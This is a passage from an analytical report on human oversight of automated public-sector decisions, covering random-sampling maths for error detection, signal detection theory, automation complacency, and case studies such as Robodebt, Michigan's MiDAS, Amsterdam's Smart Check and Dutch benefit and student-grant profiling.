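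Accounts differ on whether this software uses AI. Braun Binder presumed that it did, and a University of Antwerp overview with links last checked in June 2022 describes German tax assessment as automated with machine learning. In January 2026, Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry stated in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that AI currently plays no part in automated assessment in that state, although staff use it for research and summaries. The question had come up because members of the state parliament understood the finance minister to have said that AI was handling 18% of returns. The ministry's account deserves more weight because it runs the system, but it covers only one of Germany's sixteen states.

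The argument for secrecy is strong for thresholds but weak for almost everything else. A tax authority could publish how many returns it selected at random, how many of those were wrong and in whose favour, without helping anyone to evade tax. It could also show its criteria to an auditor in confidence. A rule for choosing whom to inspect becomes much less useful once people know how to avoid triggering it, but people are supposed to know the conditions for a subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini reports that in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, which determines who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. An agency that keeps the two kinds of rule in separate parts of its software can disclose the eligibility rules without revealing how it chooses whom to inspect.

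### What flagged cases cannot reveal

Suppose the software would get 500 of 100,000 returns wrong without human review. The 10,000 returns flagged for review contain 300 of these errors. Officials check all 10,000 and correct all 300 errors. The other 200 remain among the 90,000 returns that nobody opened.

The officials can't detect those 200 from their results, because they would have found the same 300 errors if the unopened returns had contained none, or 2,000. Checking the flagged cases more carefully doesn't help, and neither does using the results to refine the flags, since that only makes them better at finding the kinds of error they already find. With Estonia's forest permits, no amount of work on the cases the system did refer would have revealed the missing rule about green networks.

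Officials have to open some of the 90,000 to learn about them. If they choose which ones at random, they don't have to rely on the assumptions behind the flags.

If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen decision has a 0.995 probability of being correct, and the probability that *n* such decisions are all correct is 0.995ⁿ. This drops below 5% at *n* = 598, so a random sample of 598 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision.

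But the reviewer also has to recognise the error. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors in front of them, each check finds one with probability 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003. The agency then needs 998 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Checks needed if reviewers recognise every error | Checks needed if they recognise 60% |
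|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 |

The size of the caseload hardly affects these numbers. Baden-Württemberg's software assessed roughly 750,000 income tax returns in 2024, so 598 checks would have covered less than 0.1% of them. At an error rate of 0.5%, the state would have sent out about 3,700 wrong assessments.

Good flags increase the number of random checks an agency needs, because they leave fewer errors among the unflagged returns. In the example above, the error rate among those returns is only 0.22%. Officials would have to open 1,347 of them for a 95% chance of coming across at least one error, and 2,246 for the same chance of spotting one if they recognise 60% of the errors they see.

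Measuring the error rate takes more checks than finding one error. If 598 checks turn up three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%. Measuring a rate of around 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 19,000 checks. If 598 checks turn up no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.5%, but only if its reviewers catch every error. If they recognize only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 0.83%.

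Errors in code tend to cluster, which can make them easier to find. If all the wrong assessments concern people with a foreign pension, who make up 1% of taxpayers, and the software gets half of their returns wrong, the overall error rate is again 0.5%. A random sample of all returns would again need 598 checks, but five checks within the group would give a 97% chance of finding an error. It therefore makes sense to draw separate random samples from small groups with unusual circumstances, as well as a general sample to cover groups nobody has thought of.

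Section 88(5) requires a "sufficient" number of random checks but gives no figure. What counts as sufficient depends on the error rate the authority is prepared to miss, so the authority has to choose that rate first.

### Brakes that citizens pull

More random checks won't fix the problem of wrong input data, because an official who opens a return sees much the same data as the software. If an employer has reported the wrong salary, the file may look consistent, and only the employee knows the figure is wrong.

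German taxpayers can use the field required by section 150(7) of the tax code to give information that they think calls for review by an official. The country's general and social procedure codes also tell authorities to consider relevant facts that the automated process would not pick up. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that, unlike the tax code, these codes don't specify how people can ask for this. An agency working under them still has to give people a way to report such facts, because officials won't otherwise see information that doesn't fit the form.

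In Austria, people have the right to ask for a human assessment before an automated procedure ends. This can prevent harm, but only if they foresee that the software will produce an error. In Finland, people can request a correction, also called an administrative review, after the decision. The Legal Register Centre, for example, offers this to anyone who has received an automated refusal. People can see what they are objecting to at that stage, but they may already have gone without the money or permit for some weeks.

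Finnish Customs has reduced the need for such reviews. It issued around 13.7 million decisions in 2024, about 98% of them automatically, but its software generally decides only in the customer's favour. If Customs does not intend to accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. Customs also selects some cases that qualify for automation, partly by risk criteria and partly at random, for officials to check. Since January 2024, software has also been able to decide review requests under a special provision of the Customs Act, but only by granting them.

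This arrangement reserves reviewers' effort for cases where somebody stands to lose. It fits customs clearance well because most declarations are acceptable. A benefit office that rejects half its applications would gain much less from it.

Even Customs has exceptions. If a declaration lapses because the customer did nothing before the deadline, the software cancels it. The customer cannot ask for a review and can only submit a new declaration. In some correction cases, an official prepares a proposal and sends it to the customer, and the software confirms it if no reply arrives in time. The customer may not have replied because they agreed, or because the letter went to an old address.

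The main weakness of any brake that citizens pull is that some people never complain. Some don't know that software decided their case. Finnish Customs discloses the automation when a customer starts filling in a declaration, while Baden-Württemberg's tax offices rely on general data protection information on their websites. Others don't know that they have lost anything. Under Section 89 of the Fiscal Code, tax offices should prompt people who have clearly made a mistake through ignorance. An official reading a return might notice that a parent has claimed no childcare costs, but a parent who doesn't know these costs can be claimed has no reason to ask for an official.

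People who gain from an error have no reason to ask for a review either. German taxpayers who later discover that a mistake in their own return made their tax too low must report it, but this duty doesn't obviously cover a software mistake in their favour. A favourable decision can also harm someone else, so Finland keeps the right to a review in such cases.

Complaints can greatly understate the number of errors. Suppose the software gets 5,000 decisions wrong, half of them in the citizen's favour, and one in five of the people who lost out complains. The agency receives 500 justified complaints, a tenth of the errors. If it uses complaints to measure accuracy, it will underestimate the number of errors tenfold. These complaints will also come disproportionately from people who read official letters carefully and have the time to answer them.

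An agency needs both citizens' complaints and its own random checks as emergency brakes, and complaints should not replace the checks. A complaint can bring in a fact that no database holds, and it takes little effort to investigate. Random checks cover people who don't complain, and they find errors that favor citizens as well as errors that harm them. When a complaint turns out to be justified, an official can also search for everyone in the same position and correct the decisions in their cases without waiting for them to complain.

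### Who receives the case and what they may do

In Germany a flagged return goes to the tax official responsible for the case. The official can question the taxpayer, obtain certificates and files, and, if the taxpayer can't clear the matter up, ask third parties. These are the ordinary powers of a tax office, so a referral takes the case out of automated handling altogether. An official who could only confirm or reject the software's figure couldn't resolve cases in which the data were wrong.

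The official who receives a case should also see why it was selected. A flag about travel costs may lead the official to check only those costs and close the file. A randomly selected return needs to be examined in full, as section 88(5) provides. If both kinds of case are put in the same queue with the same deadline, officials may well treat the random ones as flagged returns with nothing wrong, and the sampling calculation above will no longer hold.

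Section 155(4) also lets software amend and withdraw assessments, so it could undo corrections made by hand. Suppose an official corrects an employer's wrong figure and the employer's software then sends the wrong figure again. The system has to recognise the correction and refer the conflict to an official, or the next automatic run may restore the error.

### Stopping the system

An official in a German tax office can select a single return for manual review but cannot change the rules of the risk management system, because the states' highest revenue authorities set the details in consultation with the Federal Ministry of Finance. Section 88(5) requires regular reviews of whether the system fulfils its objectives, but it does not specify who may halt the system between reviews. Before the system starts, an agency should put in writing who has that power, and it should choose someone who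 can halt the system on the day an error is discovered.

A total stop is rarely the best option. If Finnish Customs switched off all its automation, about 37,000 decisions a day would have to wait, and so would the goods. But Customs has authorised import, export, transit and other processes separately. Each authorisation records the reasons for automation, the date and the person who decided, and Customs publishes it before the process starts. Separate authorisations make it easier to stop one process while the rest continue. Australia's employment department did something similar in October 2026, when it restarted two penalties but kept its unlawful form of payment cancellation on hold.

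Sometimes the easiest way to stop errors is to delay introducing new software. Germany's states develop their tax software jointly, and when a new component unexpectedly caused errors in another state, Berlin waited to introduce it until the developers had fixed it. By September 2025, Berlin had still not introduced another component, for analysing its share of automated cases, but this was because it lacked staff and other work took priority.

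The agency can decide in advance on some grounds for stopping the process. If it believes that 0.5% of decisions are wrong and that its reviewers recognise 60% of errors, it should expect them to find about three errors in every 1,000 random checks. They would find eight or more only about 1% of the time if those estimates are right, so eight is a reasonable point at which to suspend the process and look for a cause. If someone has already traced an error to the code, one case is enough to justify a stop.

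Whoever orders a stop must also say what happens to people in the meantime. If the suspended system cancels benefits, recipients keep their money, but if it grants them, new applicants get nothing unless the agency makes provisional payments. The agency also needs to review the decisions it has already sent out. German tax software may correct past assessments automatically, so a tax office could run the affected returns again under the repaired rule. To find those returns, it needs a record of which version of the rule was applied to each one.

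## Why officials fail to stop wrong decisions

Officials may let wrong decisions through even when an agency has good referral rules, draws its random samples and gives the right person the power to halt the system. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve.

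Some officials never notice the error, while others notice something odd but don't act on it. More training may help officials who miss errors, but it does little for those who get into trouble for every file they delay.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study how radiologists and baggage screeners search images. When an official reviews decisions, stopping a wrong one is a hit, letting a wrong one through is a miss, and stopping a correct one is a false alarm.

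How often officials stop wrong decisions, and how often they stop correct ones, depends on their sensitivity and their threshold. Sensitivity is how well an official can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The threshold, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how much evidence of an error the official needs before acting. Two officials who are equally good at spotting errors may still stop very different numbers of decisions if one needs less evidence than the other.

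Suppose an official reviews 400 automated decisions a day and one in 200 is wrong. If the official catches 60% of the two daily errors, an average of 0.8 a day get through, or 160 in a year of 200 working days. The official also catches 240 errors that year and could easily conclude that the oversight works.

Suppose the official also stops 2% of the correct decisions, about eight a day. Psychologists calculate sensitivity as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here that gives 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. If sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold moves, hits and false alarms rise or fall together:

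| Over 200 working days | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 240 | 160 | about 1,600 |
| Lower threshold, same sensitivity | 320 | 80 | about 5,700 |
| Higher threshold, same sensitivity | 160 | 240 | about 420 |
| Better sensitivity, same false alarm rate | 320 | 80 | about 1,600 |

These figures assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, which real case files will match only roughly. On that assumption, if officials are told to "be more careful" but get no better information, halving the misses means about 4,100 more needless stops, or 51 for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile if a needless stop takes ten minutes and a miss costs a family a month's rent, but not if every stop delays a payment by three weeks.

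### When errors are rare

In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the same problem among professionals, with miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The official in the example works with a base rate of 0.5%, lower than the 1% in Wolfe's experiment.

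Most of this research suggests that people miss rare targets because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes earlier work as consistently finding that when targets become rare, people demand more evidence before they report one but can tell targets from other items about as well as before. They may also stop searching sooner.

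In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If mind wandering is also the main cause in government offices, telling officials to be more suspicious will achieve little, because they are thinking about something else when a wrong decision comes up.

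Officials probably also learn from feedback to stop fewer files. They soon find out when they have stopped a file needlessly, but they find out about a missed error only if somebody complains. Caruso and colleagues report that in a road hazard test, people became reluctant to report rare hazards only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. These experiments used images rather than benefit claims.

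Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Many of those studies used brief signals that watchers missed if they looked away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A case file does too, so the half-hour limit applies better to an official watching a dashboard for alerts than to one reading files at their own pace.

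Bainbridge proposed leaving the monitoring to automatic alarms, but it is unclear who would notice if an alarm failed. In the Estonian forest permit case, the system gave officials no sign that a permit needed judgement. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes what researchers call an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert.

Lowering the miss rate for rare targets has proved difficult. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. Detection improved only when they added short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people got feedback. False alarms also rose, so the bursts probably made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognizing one. An agency that plants known errors among real files may get a similar effect.

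### A system that is nearly always right

People also stop checking because they have never found an error, whereas frequent failures keep a machine's operators alert. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found this complacency among both experts and novices, and it was worse when other tasks competed for their attention.

Better software can leave the public better off even if it makes officials less alert. Suppose an agency makes 400 decisions a day, one in 20 is wrong, and an alert official catches 90% of the errors. On average, two errors a day get through. If better software then cuts the error rate to one in 200 and the official, now bored, catches only 60%, the average falls to 0.8. The danger is that the software suddenly gets worse while the official is still relying on its record.

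Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and was always wrong in the last ten. They also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last ten cases as a further clue.

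Participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Half the participants had to answer before they saw the system's answer, a common recommendation for keeping people alert. In the last ten cases, they did worse than the other half, at 52% against 65%.

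Since the advice in those last cases was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, participants could answer correctly only by rejecting it. They rejected it more than half the time, yet most didn't realise that the system had broken down. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the system, so they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. The experiment compressed a complete breakdown into 40 cases. A real fault may develop more slowly or affect only some people, which would presumably make it harder to notice.

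Complacency may be worst when an automated decision is too harsh, which is also when it does citizens the most harm. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes a randomised experiment in which education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score attached. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if they believed AI had produced the score than if they believed a person had. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no measurable difference.

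### Skills that officials no longer use

Operators who only monitor a process lose the skill of running it. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time something goes wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Their successors would never have had those skills. The same could happen in a benefit office. Someone who used to calculate entitlements by hand may sense that a figure is too low for a family of five, while a colleague hired after automation has only seen the software's figures.

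Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, asking a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable is an "impossible task". This is too pessimistic for bound decisions, because an official who has the law and the facts can redo the calculation, though not for 400 cases a day. Her argument applies better to decisions where nobody in the agency could do the calculation.

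In 2016 Arkansas's Department of Human Services replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that decided how much home care disabled people would get. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) recounts that the algorithm cut an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were worse off. In court, the agency and its partners admitted that they had not detected the errors the claimants had found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to do so. The officials had the power to stop wrong decisions but could not have known when to use it. A federal court stopped the agency from using the system.

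To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea was "laughable". Benefit officials could decide a few cases a week from the original documents before seeing the software's answer. Budgeting for this time is hard to justify because the systems that may need the most training are the most reliable ones, which seem to need people least. Some operators would welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching to manual control.

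### Sixty-seven seconds a file

An official who clears 400 decisions in seven and a half hours without breaks has about 67 seconds for each. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people with very little time to decide stay close to the algorithm's suggestion.

Giving officials more time per file doesn't necessarily stop more errors. Suppose the official reads a random half of the files, spending twice as long on each, and now catches 90% of the errors in them. The official would catch 180 errors a year, fewer than the 240 caught by skimming every file. Slower reading is worthwhile if the official also finds out why each decision went wrong and someone corrects the rule, since one correction can prevent hundreds of errors.

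More time doesn't help when the evidence is missing. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a person can detect a fault only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. If a screen shows only the income the software used, the official can't see that it came from the wrong year. Showing the payslip next to that figure improves sensitivity, the official's ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones. A large warning on every file mostly lowers the threshold for suspecting an error, until officials learn to click it away.

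### What stopping costs the official

Officials have nothing more to do on a file they let through, but if they stop it, they have to write a reason, perhaps ask a supervisor, and explain the delay to the applicant. Barot notes that if people hold the algorithm responsible for a decision, departing from it can seem risky to the official, who then becomes responsible.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. The official in the example stops about nine files a day, and about eight of them turn out to be correct. A manager who reviews those stops sees an official who is wrong 87% of the time, although the official prevents 240 wrong decisions a year. If the manager also sets a target for files cleared per day, the threshold will rise further. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

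In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) expect people who can only let a process continue or halt it to be especially prone to fatigue and automation bias, and to lack the courage or the perceived authority to halt anything. An official with smaller powers, such as correcting a figure or holding one payment for a day, risks less by acting on a doubt.

### Robodebt

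Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reports.

The department had compared welfare records with tax data for years, and the comparison turned up far more discrepancies than its staff could investigate. Compliance officers selected about 20,000 cases a year. They questioned the person concerned and could obtain payslips from the employer. An officer could notice, for instance, that two jobs in the data were really one, with the same employer listed under two names.

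In 2016 the department moved this work to an online system. It wrote to people and told them to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the tax office's annual figure, the software could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. No officer had to check the result first. The department had previously handled about 20,000 cases a year, and now sent as many as 20,000 letters a week.

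The averaging was wrong because people report their income, and qualify for benefits, fortnight by fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 from July to December, lose the job, and correctly report no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns this person an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and so creates a debt for money they were entitled to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

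Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that this kind of income averaging did not fit the legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. From the same year, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, so it avoided a court ruling that would have applied to everyone else. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions failed to end the scheme.

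The department had removed the check before a debt went out, so no official was in a position to stop individual errors. Those with the power to stop the whole scheme did not use it for about three years after the criticism became loud. By then, ministers and department heads needed a lower threshold for stopping the scheme, not better sensitivity, but stopping would have meant giving up budgeted savings and admitting that earlier debts were unlawful. The outside checks failed too. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. According to SBS, a later investigation found that 12 public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct.

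### Michigan's fraud findings

Calo and Citron also mention the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state launched in October 2013 and used to assess and terminate unemployment benefits. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked after finding work. The software could find claimants guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days or gave the wrong answer.

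Fraud requires intent, but no official considered whether these people had meant to deceive anyone. The software could also spread an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. People had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times the amount, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

By August 2015 the software had made about 40,000 fraud findings on its own. Agency staff later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93% were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

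This safeguard was also missing. With an error rate of 93%, an official who checked just two findings at random would have had a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one error. But human involvement alone would not have been enough. The agency's review still found that about 44% of fraud findings were wrong where staff had taken some part. Those officials started from an accusation the software had already generated, and may have had little information to weigh against it.

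### When staff did catch the error

Officials do sometimes resist wrong recommendations. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, which is otherwise sceptical about oversight, cites a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova as a promising example. At the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw wrong risk scores for some families. The researchers compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

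The workers had advantages that the participants in the heart-sound experiment lacked. They could question the caller and look up the family's records, which gave them evidence that didn't come from the score. They also got regular practice because they had to decide every case. But they corrected individual decisions and did not stop the faulty software. A weekly count of how often workers disagreed with the score might have exposed the fault sooner, just as a count of rejected advice would have exposed a problem with the heart-sound system.

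Gaube and colleagues therefore want different people to do these two jobs. Some would correct single outputs as they appear, while others would watch the totals over days or weeks and could have the system changed. Australia's employment department did the second job in July 2024, a year after the Robodebt report, when it halted the payment cancellations that had been unlawful since the change from "must" to "may". Job seekers kept their payments during the halt, so it did them no harm, but it came more than two years late.

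## Building a risk profile and handing it to an official

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could disregard a wrong score because they could question the caller and read the family's records. Many officials in the assessor role have less information. What they can do with a risk profile depends on choices other people made while building it. Several of those choices are value judgments, although they tend to look technical by the time an official opens the file.

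### From an outcome to a list of names

Between 2019 and 2023 Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department, and the city wanted software to take over this first screening. The city disclosed the model to journalists, so outsiders can read about most of the choices behind it in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

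The team chose to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that could cover both a concealed bank account and an honest mistake on a form. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't instead build software to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Which aim to pursue is a political question, but members of the city council learned about the project only in March 2023, after years of work.

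The developers then needed past cases with known results, so they used 3,400 earlier investigations, labelled with the investigators' conclusions. If investigators had been quicker to suspect one ethnic group, the model would reproduce that bias.

Labels can mislead even if every investigator is fair. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and 200 people in each group are overpaid. An agency checks 600 people in the first group and finds 12 overpayments. It checks 100 people in the second group and finds 2. If the developers count everyone else as correctly paid, the first group seems six times as prone to overpayment. The officials who chose whom to check in earlier years have then shaped the model, probably without knowing that one would be built.

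Smart Check used 15 features, or pieces of information about the applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender and nationality, and they dropped age after hearing from the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. They also avoided postcodes, which can act as a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Other proxies are harder to spot. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), by the Dutch research institute TNO, gives the example of flagging people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers, although paying in cash is more common in some cultures.

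The data scientists chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how much each feature contributed to a score. Developers who choose a more opaque model for a small gain in accuracy are also deciding that the official does not need to know the reasons for a score.

Any application that scored above 0.56 went for investigation. With a lower threshold, an agency catches more errors but also investigates more people who have made none. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many needless investigations one discovered error is worth. An agency can easily leave this decision to its data scientists or base it on how many investigators are available. Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients and referred the top tenth, according to Lighthouse Reports. Under such a rule, the number of people referred does not depend on how many were overpaid.

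The last choice is what to show the official. Smart Check showed which data had led to the label, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. One enforcement official judged whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit. Staff in that department also handled unflagged applications and could still refer one for investigation. Officials therefore had several chances to disagree with the software, provided they had the time and evidence to do so.

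### What a flag means

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claimants and overpays 2,000 of them (2%). A model flags 60% of the overpaid claimants and wrongly flags 10% of the other 98,000. Its list then contains 11,000 people, of whom 1,200 (10.9%) were overpaid and 9,800 were not. The model misses the remaining 800 overpaid claimants.

The model flags 10% of correctly paid people, and 89% of the people it flags are correctly paid. An official assessing a flag needs the second figure. An official who hears only that the model wrongly flags 10% of people may conclude that a flag is 90% likely to be right.

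The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the flag, the odds that a claimant is overpaid are 2 to 98. The model flags 60% of overpaid claimants and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by six, to 12 to 98, which is a probability of 10.9%. An official can only work this out if the agency supplies the base rate along with the model's two flagging rates.

The flag is still useful, because officials who checked 11,000 claimants at random would find about 220 overpayments instead of 1,200. A flag justifies opening a file, but most flagged claimants have not been overpaid, so it is a poor reason to distrust them.

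Moving the threshold changes these numbers. In the table below, the middle row is the example above, and the other two show what might happen with a stricter or looser threshold:

| Threshold | Overpaid people flagged | Correctly paid people flagged | Flags that are right | Overpaid people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 600 | 1,960 | 23% | 1,400 |
| As above | 1,200 | 9,800 | 11% | 800 |
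| Looser | 1,600 | 24,500 | 6% | 400 |

How often flags are right depends as much on the base rate as on the model. With the original threshold, the flags would be right 86% of the time if half of all claimants were overpaid, and 31% of the time if 7% were. Smart Check's training data differed from real life in roughly this way, with more than half of the cases labelled "investigation-worthy" when caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A developer who measures how often flags are right on data like these will give officials far too high a figure.

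Officials can misread a flag in other ways. *The agency of algorithms* cites studies of criminal justice in which professionals confused correlation with cause, or risk with blame. An overpaid claimant may have done nothing wrong, since the agency may have made the mistake. Officials may also count the same fact twice. If the model raised someone's score because they moved often, an official may see the moves in the file and take them as confirmation, even though the score already reflects them.

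Nor does the absence of a flag clear anyone. In the example, two in five overpaid claimants never appear on the list.

### Childcare benefits: a high score without a reason

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk classification model for childcare benefits in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, drawing on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The developers compared past applications that had turned out correct with ones that had turned out incorrect, and the model gave points for several dozen risk factors. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

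One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and applicants who weren't received higher scores. That seems to make nationality a risk factor, although the government told Amnesty International that it did not.

The official who received the application was not told why it had scored so high, and could do little except look for something wrong in the file. These files often contained an error. A missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits already paid and stop future ones. Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. Officials who review files this way will confirm many high scores, whether or not the model is good at finding fraud.

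Parents had to supply more evidence, but when they asked what was missing, they often got no answer. The reviewing officials could not have told parents why the model had selected them. If a parent with a fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments.

Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers suffered in the scandal, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their anti-fraud operation, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

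### Student grants: bias that officials added

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. For vocational students in 2024, it was about €297 a month instead of €91. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check.

According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the developers relied on their experience and "common sense" to build the profile. They used no machine learning. Students scored between 0 and 180 points, with higher scores for those who were younger or registered at an address close to their parents. The developers then applied a weight of 1.2 for students at the two lowest levels of vocational education and 0.8 for university students. DUO never evaluated whether these assumptions were right.

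Officials worked through each region's list in order of score and chose whom to visit. Their instructions pointed them towards students registered with a relative or at a crowded address, and away from student housing and people living alone. They had some discretion within these instructions.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) measured the effect of each step with data from the national statistics office on nearly 249,000 students who received the larger grant in 2014. The profile labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. After officials made their selection, the ratio was 6.2. The profile can't account for all of that disparity, because officials selected students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often within the high-risk category and 1.8 times as often within the low-risk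 one.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that the instructions could have produced the gap. For example, skipping student housing would do so if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live there. But the auditors did not investigate the cause. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits, but that nobody followed this up.

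Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. That ratio is lower than 6.2, apparently because visits to these students more often ended in a finding of misuse. Algorithm Audit could not tell whether this meant the officials had been right to suspect them, because DUO's random sample was too small to show how common misuse was in each group and because the auditors could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased.

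The education minister stopped the profiling in June 2023 and ordered DUO to select students at random. In October 2024 a district court annulled a decision because a discriminatory profile had led to the investigation, and in November the minister announced that the government would reverse all decisions based on the profile. The government set aside €61 million for compensation, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

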